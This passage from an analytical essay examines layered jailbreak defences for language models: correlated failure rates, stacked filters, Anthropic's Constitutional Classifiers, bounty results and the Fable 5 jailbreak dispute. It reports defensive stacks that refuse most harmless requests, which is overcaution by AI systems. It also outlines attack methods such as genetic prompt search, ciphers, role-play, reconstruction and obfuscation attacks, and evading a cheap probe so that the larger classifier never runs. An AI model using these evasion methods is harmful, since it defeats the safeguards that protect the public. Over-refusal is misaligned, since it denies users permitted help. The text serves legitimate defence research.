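When each layer misses 10% of attacks, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The share of attacks that pass both layers is therefore 1% at ρ = 0, 5.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 10% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, the second layer stops only 45% of the attacks that pass the first, compared with 90% at ρ = 0. The ideal correlation is about −0.11, at which no attack passes both layers.

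A low correlation can be misleading if one layer is much stronger than the other. Suppose one layer misses 1% of attacks, the other misses 10%, and the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one does. The weaker layer then adds no protection, even though ρ is only 0.30.

### Programs and detectors that fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests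 and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 in all were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that the usual calculation can overstate how much extra versions help, not that extra versions are useless.

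Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But they may not prevent shared mistakes. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that models from different providers also make correlated errors.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the mathematics of N-version programming to systems that detect break-ins. In their model, an attack x has a probability θ_A(x) of getting past detector A and θ_B(x) of getting past detector B. Even if the detectors behave independently on each particular attack, the share of all attacks that both miss is

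Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other.

For example, suppose that one attack in five is hard, and that each of two detectors misses half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each detector then misses 10% of all attacks. If their misses on hard attacks are independent, both miss 20% × ½ × ½ = 5% of all attacks, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.44, even though the detectors share no flaw.

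Littlewood and Strigini say that keeping detectors separate, such as by using different developers and machines, can at best be expected to reduce the covariance to zero. To do better, the designer has to pick a detector that is especially strong against the attacks the others miss. The two best detectors may therefore make a worse pair than one good detector and a mediocre one with different weaknesses. To find such pairs, a designer needs miss rates for each type of attack, not just an average.

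How much redundancy helps also depends on the attacker. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which are in different parts of the world. Physically destroying them all would take close to 13 times the effort of destroying one, but a flaw in software they all used would let an attacker into every one with little extra work.

### Attackers can search for the overlap

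These formulas assume a fixed mix of attacks, but a real attacker can look for inputs that every layer misses. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combined defences for image classifiers this way, with full knowledge of how each one worked.

One of them, feature squeezing, simplifies an image by rounding its colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and by smoothing it, which removes large changes to a few. If the classifier's answers for the original and simplified images differ too much, the defence flags the image. The developers of feature squeezing had reported 99.74% accuracy in a test on older attacks. He et al. fooled the classifier without being flagged on every image they tried. Compared with attacking rounding alone, they had to change the image 23% more on handwritten digits but less on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

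They also combined three detectors from separate research teams, any one of which could flag an input. The average ℓ2 size of the change needed for a successful attack rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three. Spread evenly across the image, a change of 0.18 would alter each colour value by less than 1 out of 255.

Attacks made for one of these detectors fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. The detectors with little overlap gave little extra protection, because the search worked on all three at once and only had to find one altered image that they all missed.

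### Seven layers around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed built their stack around Vicuna 7B, a small open model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak, and repeated the experiment on the more cautious Llama 2 7B. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects.

The researchers' main attack was a genetic search, which mutates and selects prompts much as EvadeML did with PDF files. It put sentences from a fixed pool before the harmful request and typically tried 720 prompts per request. In a second attack, another language model revised its prompts based on the target's replies, with 24 tries per request. Both attacks adapted to the layer they faced, and the researchers ran each three times with different random choices.

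| Layer on Vicuna | How it works | Success of genetic search | Success of rewording model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Looks for signs of harm in an early part of the network | 75% | 21% | 15% |
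| Middle probe | Does the same halfway through the network | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Guard model | A separate model that screens prompts and replies | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Garbles several copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of replies | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that people often confuse:

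- Can an attacker reach the same harmful goals past each layer, using a different prompt for each?
- Do the layers miss the same prompts?
- How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed?

The film club's chatbot shows why the answers can differ. Suppose one filter blocks the word "ending" and another blocks misspelled words. A member can get past the word filter by misspelling "ending", and past the spelling filter by writing it correctly. Either filter alone would let out the same secret, but neither prompt gets past both. The formula for two layers is about shared prompts, so we can't put into it a list of the goals an attacker reached past each layer separately.

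### Whether an attacker can reach the same goals

For each pair of layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the requests on which the genetic search had succeeded. The correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs without the guard model, which looks like strong evidence that those layers share weaknesses.

But two runs of the same search with no defence at all had an average correlation of 0.62. As with Best-of-N, some requests were much easier than others, so any two runs tended to succeed on the same ones. Five pairs of layers had correlations above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is within the range of the three estimates behind that average (0.56 to 0.66). So no pair measurably exceeded the undefended level. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model removed 71% of the average correlation.

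The experiment does not show that the correlation of about 0.62 comes from the layers rather than from the requests. This is not evidence that the layers are independent, since independent layers would have a correlation near 0. Requests that are hard for both layers also reduce the value of adding a second layer, as in Littlewood and Strigini's model.

The test could also have missed a real shared weakness. The uncertainty range for a typical pair was 0.34 wide, much too wide to detect a small excess. Five of the seven layers hardly affected the genetic search, so comparing two of them was almost the same as comparing two undefended runs. A result near 0.62 was therefore expected, and it reveals little about what the layers would have in common if they worked.

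### Whether the layers miss the same prompts

To compare the layers on the same prompts, the researchers gave every layer 800 final prompts from the genetic searches. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

The inactive layers were useful against some attacks. The likelihood filter stopped all the prompts that ended in a string of optimised gibberish, and the middle probe caught 89% of undisguised harmful requests. Neither stopped the genetic search, which used ordinary sentences and adapted to the layer blocking it.

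The guard model's effectiveness depended just as much on the attack. It cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, apparently because it flagged the stock sentences as signs of a jailbreak. The rewording model succeeded against it 19% of the time, with a thirtieth as many tries. The guard seems to have stopped very few of these attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of them failed, but 78% failed with no defence.

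The refusal-priming prompt showed the opposite pattern, doing nothing against the genetic search but reducing the rewording model's success from 22% to 7%. These figures come from separate searches, so they are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that the two layers could complement each other as Littlewood and Strigini recommend. A designer who had tested only against the genetic search would probably have removed the priming prompt.

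### Attacking the whole stack

The genetic search succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%) against all seven layers together, compared with 9 of 300 against the guard model alone. The other six layers therefore added almost no measurable protection against this attack.

The researchers also tested the stack without the guard. They predicted its failure rate by counting the requests for which the search had beaten each of the six remaining layers separately, which gave 47%. The actual rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the best single layer. They then attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

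Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers, but chance explains at least part of it. The prediction counts a request only if every separate search succeeds, so one unlucky search removes it. Even two layers that did nothing would show a gap. With a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, two searches both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of requests, 7 points below the true rate. The gaps for the four real pairs were between 7 and 9 points.

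It is still better to measure the assembled stack than to rely on results for its parts. Attackers don't have to beat every layer at once, since other researchers have defeated safeguard pipelines by breaking their stages one after another.

### False refusals add up faster than protection

The full stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests. The researchers had predicted 60, because that was how many at least one layer had refused on its own. Luck in a search can't explain the gap, because nobody searched for harmless requests that the stack would refuse.

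The extra 23 refusals came from combining safeguards. For example, the priming prompt makes the model more cautious, and the aggregator then gives it several garbled copies of the request. Either change alone may not cause a refusal, but the two together can.

Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack stopped two more attacks out of 300 but raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests chosen because models often refuse them, the full stack refused 99.5%, while the undefended model refused 16%.

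Results were more extreme on Llama 2, where none of the 300 attack attempts on the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless request. Without any added layers, Llama 2 refused half of the matched harmless requests.

Setting each layer to be lenient did not prevent this. The researchers had adjusted the two text filters and the two probes to block only about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but the middle probe still blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the main test, which were on sensitive subjects. The rate for everyday use should be lower, but the 1% figure was a poor guide to how the probe would treat harmless requests on such subjects.

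### Layers that work in different ways

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found two layers whose misses overlapped very little. The test used 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. One layer checked each action against 174 fixed text patterns. The other layers were language models acting as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of 0.43. The fixed rules missed 13.4% on their own and 1.3% when paired with one of these judges, about what independent misses would produce.

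Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of actions that the whole stack misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

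A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

Yang's results are consistent with the rules and judges being independent, but also with some correlation between them. Nobody tried to evade the rules or the judges. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one collection covering unfamiliar systems.

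*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) also found shrinking returns from layers of the same kind. The best single filter on a model's output reduced attack success by 71% on average. The best combinations of two, three and four filters reduced it by 84%, 87% and 88%. The third filter alone would have cut attack success by 67%, but it stopped less than a fifth of the attacks the first two let through.

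Combining different kinds of layer did better. A stack with two input filters, an added instruction and three output filters reduced attack success by 97.4%. On two newer models, the recommended combinations wrongly refused between 1.2% and 8.0% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 0%. These results are much better than Alotaibi and Ahmed's, but Luo and Han chose their attacks for their success against undefended models. They acknowledge that this may leave out attacks aimed at particular defences.

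### A layered defence against ten attempts

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a smaller stack against fixed and adaptive attacks. Like Spotlighting, the stack marks the user's message as data. It also adds a reminder of the model's safety duties. The model then rereads its answer in a fresh context, without the user's message, and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

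The fixed test sent 300 harmful requests once each. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request and could see the replies. The researchers measured false refusals on 250 harmless requests worded to look harmful.

| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Qwen, false refusals | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama, ten attempts | Llama, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
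| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate in every test, but with ten attempts per request, attacks still succeeded on 45% of requests to Qwen. The defence also raised the false refusal rate by 10 percentage points on Qwen and almost 18 on Llama. On Llama, its advantage over the reminder alone was small enough to be due to chance.

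Most of the increase in attack success came from having more attempts rather than from reading the replies. In a test with 100 requests on Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could see the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. As with Best-of-N, hiding information from the attacker doesn't help much if the attacker can try again.

Bayoumi and colleagues say that the two input defences, the reminder and Spotlighting, fail on largely the same requests. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that beat Spotlighting also beat the reminder. If the failures were unrelated, 60% would have done so, so the correlation is only about 0.3. When the researchers reran the attack with new random choices, about a quarter of the outcomes changed, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between two runs against the same target. By Alotaibi and Ahmed's standard,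 the 73% is therefore no evidence that the two defences share a weakness.

The fixed test gives better evidence that the two input defences overlap. With both in place on Qwen, 18.3% of attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 20.3% with Spotlighting alone. Adding the output check reduced this to 9.7%. Unlike the output check, both input defences depend on the model obeying an instruction while it reads the attacker's text.

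In an earlier version of the stack, one layer weakened the others. To spare harmless requests, the stack applied its input defences only when a classifier flagged a message as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, so the input defences didn't run on them, and these requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

The output check also caused fewer false refusals than the input defences, accounting for 16 of the layered defence's 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. Using the check alone might keep much of the protection with fewer false refusals, although the researchers didn't test this against the adaptive attacker. Its main weakness is that the same model writes and checks the answers, so the check misses any harmful answer that the model doesn't classify as harmful. A company with more resources can train separate classifiers to check answers and keep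 updating them, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers.

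## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a defence that is kept up to date

Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen what people send to Anthropic's Claude models and what Claude writes back. Anthropic published the first version in January 2025. Since then it has paid people to break the classifiers, and has redesigned and retrained them while the public was using them. Few of the defences that researchers break in published tests are maintained this way.

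The first classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. They reason that a novice who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and has no way to check them, so a trick that works on one question is of little use. A universal jailbreak, however, effectively removes the safeguards.

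### From written rules to training examples

The developers build the classifiers in four steps:

1. They write a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is allowed and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
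3. Programs translate and reword these examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several such changes. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The developers train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, adding a large collection of harmless requests to limit false refusals.

In the third step, the defender itself uses mutation operators. Classifiers generally became more robust as the team added more kinds of rewriting, added more data or used larger models. In early experiments, the team instead trained Claude itself to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but what the model learned from attacks in ordinary text often didn't carry over to code.

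After each token (a word or part of a word) that Claude writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The input classifier also blocks attempts to agree on a code with Claude, because the output classifier might miss a harmful answer written in code.

### Two tests and a public challenge

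The best-known results for the first version come from two different systems.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active red-teamers, over 3,000 hours | Thousands of automatically generated attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
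| Added compute | High | 23.7% |

The red-teamers tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. None of their 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no red-teamer got answers to more than six across all their reports.

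If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to suggest that the classifiers greatly reduce the help a novice could get. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. This is doubtful, because an attack that works on one question often works on others.

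On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude with only its ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of these prompts, because the red-teamers had often disguised their requests so heavily that the meaning changed.

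But the version the red-teamers tested refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable, and they had not tested the improved version. Its 4.4% attack success rate comes from a static test, though the test included kinds of rewriting absent from the system's training. The improved version refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase too small to be statistically significant.

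Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying between 3 and 10 February 2025. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline universal jailbreak that required feeding the model parts of an answer. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

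The challenge made attacking easier in two ways. An automatic grader told attackers whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the attackers beat a fixed defence.

### Judging the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of attack that got past the first design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example with code names that make sense only to someone who has read the question. Neither classifier in the first design had access to the whole conversation.

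These disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The team was not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the model's capability even less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It needed 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced, so the team looked for savings. The final system works like this:

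1. A linear probe monitors every exchange. It calculates a weighted sum of Claude's activations, the numbers that the network produces as it processes text. These already exist, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. In one example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
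3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier,

where each z is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of an estimated probability p that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe puts the probability at 90% and the classifier at 30%. Their log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, so z = 0.55 × 2.20 − 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.83, which corresponds to about 70%.

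Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge unfinished answers. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that paragraph. To avoid this, the team gave the token at position t the weight

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ),

where z̄_t is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, τ controls how concentrated the weights are, and the sum runs over all positions s. The tokens that look most harmful to the probe count most, so it can rate the shared opening as harmless at little cost. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalise a confident false alarm.

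The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which fits the earlier finding that different kinds of layer combine best. The design is still vulnerable because an attacker who keeps the probe's score low avoids the larger classifier. A similar arrangement caused most of the failures in an early version of Bayoumi and colleagues' stack. Anthropic can reduce this risk by setting the probe's threshold low, since sending a harmless exchange to the second stage uses some computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

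### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their reconstruction of the first design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got acceptable answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions. Each answer was graded against a list of expected details and had to score at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Compute, relative to first design | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
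|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find and worked on six or seven of the eight questions. No attack got the model to answer all eight with even half the detail of an undefended model. The paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that no attack got answers to all eight in detail comparable to an undefended model's.

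The saving in computation is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together provide better evidence of a gain, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the first design. The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own reconstruction of the first design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

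Another abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on the ICLR website, reports a 5.4-fold reduction in computation, a 0.036% refusal rate and 560,000 queries. Those figures describe the two-stage system without the probe. The full paper's abstract describes the final system and reports a 40-fold reduction, a 0.05% refusal rate and 1,700 hours. Both reductions are relative to the exchange classifier.

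The two-stage system also shows the limits of a bounty programme. No participant found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to every question, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort. Automated attacks can also break classifiers of this kind, so hours of human work don't fully measure the resources an attack requires.

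Some failures were not classification errors. During the first bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team discovered that a software error was letting up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the complete working system as well as the classifiers.

### Hours of expert work

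The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

Davies also found that a model's score on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks.

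The institute's seven hours is the time that skilled people needed to succeed, whereas Anthropic's 1,736 hours is the total for everyone who took part in its bounty programme, including those who found nothing. The 30 hours for the vulnerability is the figure its finder reported. A defence that survives thousands of hours of mixed effort may therefore be broken by a good team in a day or two.

Seven hours at an assumed $200 an hour costs $1,400. That would put off someone who is curious, but not a well-funded group that badly wants the answers.

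### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch that an outside bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Its stated goal was to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale.

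Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Schneier also wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed (*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026). But Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

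Pliny and Anthropic were using different definitions of a jailbreak. Pliny had apparently persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic counts only attacks that also get past the separate classifiers and give real help with something dangerous. The published examples don't establish that Pliny's attack met this definition, but the main evidence that it didn't is Anthropic's own review of recent usage, which outsiders can't check.

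The Amazon report that led the US government to restrict the model raised the same question of what counts. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, which would mean the technique gave attackers nothing new.

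The government's order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic explains the Amazon case by pointing to what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. According to the company, this was true of every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June. A wide margin could also give early warning if attackers get harmless requests through first and someone reports it. But it also blocks legitimate users' requests, and the classifier that Anthropic added in June blocks routine coding and debugging more often.

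Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors. For example, a model that discovered the serious Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding the flaw today doesn't help them because every scanner detects it.

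This scale is a sensible measure of added danger but a poor measure of a defence over time. SC Media reported in June that Anthropic expected other companies to release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. Once they do, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 will drop to 0 on the scale even if the classifiers have not improved.

### Discovery against repair

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers should expect jailbreaks and concentrate on blocking them quickly once they appear. Their defence takes a few examples of a new attack, generates many similar ones and trains a classifier on them. It greatly reduced the success of attacks similar to the examples and of unfamiliar ones, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The test used a benchmark of existing attacks, so nobody was trying to get past the updated classifier.

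In practice, attackers and defenders are in a race, and both the difficulty of finding a jailbreak and the speed of repair affect who is ahead. Suppose attackers find r universal jailbreaks a week, at random times, and each works until the developer has detected it (which takes D weeks) and repaired it (R weeks). The share of the time during which at least one jailbreak works is

1 − e^(−r(D + R)).

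The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, attackers who put in 1,000 hours a week would find one every 3.7 weeks on average. If detection and repair together take 18 days, attackers have at least one working jailbreak about half the time. If they take one day, that falls to 4% of the time. Making jailbreaks twice as hard to find reduces this share as much as repairing them twice as fast.

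The 18 days run from the government's order to Anthropic's announcement of the new classifier and include reviews with the government and Amazon, so retraining alone may be quicker. Nobody could exploit Fable 5 in the meantime because it was offline, but a company can't withdraw its main product every time someone finds a jailbreak. For the most severe cases, Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

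Detection may be the harder part. A bounty gives people a reason to report the jailbreaks they find, and Anthropic opened a new programme for cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned. But someone who plans to use a jailbreak will keep it secret, which could make D much longer than R. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

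CybersecAsia describes research led by the Alan Turing Institute on coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. The tested system rejected the great majority of direct malicious requests but complied with all of them when the researchers split each one into harmless-looking steps. A classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time could miss such an attack if the attacker spreads the steps over several conversations.

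Anthropic can repair its defence more easily than the maintainers of open-source software, who have a backlog of unpatched flaws, because a new classifier protects every user at once. But KataGo's owner could also retrain it against any known attack, and attackers kept finding new ones. The exchange classifier was a more fundamental repair than KataGo's retraining because it fixed the weakness that had let a whole family of disguises work. This may be why red-teamers found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt afterwards.

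The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, argues that checks built inside one company share the same blind spots and fail together. He proposes that many independent groups build checks, any one of which could block an answer. Anthropic already uses outsiders as attackers, through its bounties and government testers, but it builds the classifiers itself. Independent checks would probably catch more attacks, but their false refusals would also add up if any one check could block an answer.

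### What narrow coverage contributes

The classifiers of 2025 and January 2026 covered a small part of what people ask a chatbot about, which makes a low overall refusal rate much easier to achieve. Suppose one request in 500 is close to the forbidden subject and the classifier wrongly blocks a quarter of those. The overall refusal rate is then 0.05%, but a chemist who works close to that subject would find the system almost unusable. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

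Protection can be just as concentrated on particular subjects. In the UK institute's tests, experts needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. The figure of seven hours to break a model therefore applies to the subjects its developer has chosen to defend. On other subjects, attackers may face only the model's ordinary refusals.

A narrow subject also makes the defence easier to build and test. Developers can write detailed rules, generate training examples close to the boundary and have hundreds of people attack the same few questions. But the system may do well on those questions and protect the rest of the subject less well. Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions for the later tests, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

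Fable 5 shows that classifiers interrupt more use when they cover more subject matter. Anthropic decided that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons might no longer be enough, because models had become better at scientific work and a well-resourced attacker might disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research. It therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The classifiers for all subjects together interrupted up to 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of requests for the January 2026 system. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests, but the difference is very large.

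Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless biology and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related interruptions by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no red-teaming results for the new version. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, so professional biologists can't rely on Fable 5.

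Cybersecurity is harder to divide in this way, because security staff and criminals make many of the same requests. The universal jailbreak standard also suits cybersecurity less well, because a skilled attacker might need only a single exploit for a widely used program, while a novice building a chemical weapon may need help with many steps.

For now, Fable 5's classifiers aim to block exploit development and penetration testing for everyone, even authorised testers. Anthropic gives selected security organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and has planned a similar programme for biologists. This lets the classifiers stay strict for the public, but the defence then also depends on verifying approved users' identities and securing their accounts.

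## Proofs that some attack always gets through

Tests can show that attackers beat particular defences, but not that every possible defence can be beaten. Several researchers have tried to settle that question with mathematics. Most of their theorems are narrower than the claim that no AI safeguard can ever be secure, although news reports often present them as proof of it.

### No program detects every virus without error

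Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, studied programs that spread by copying themselves, sometimes in altered form, into other programs. Cohen proved that no detector can always correctly determine from a program's code whether the program is a virus.

Suppose somebody has written such a detector, D. An attacker can then write a program that contains a copy of D and works like this:

1. The program runs D on its own code.
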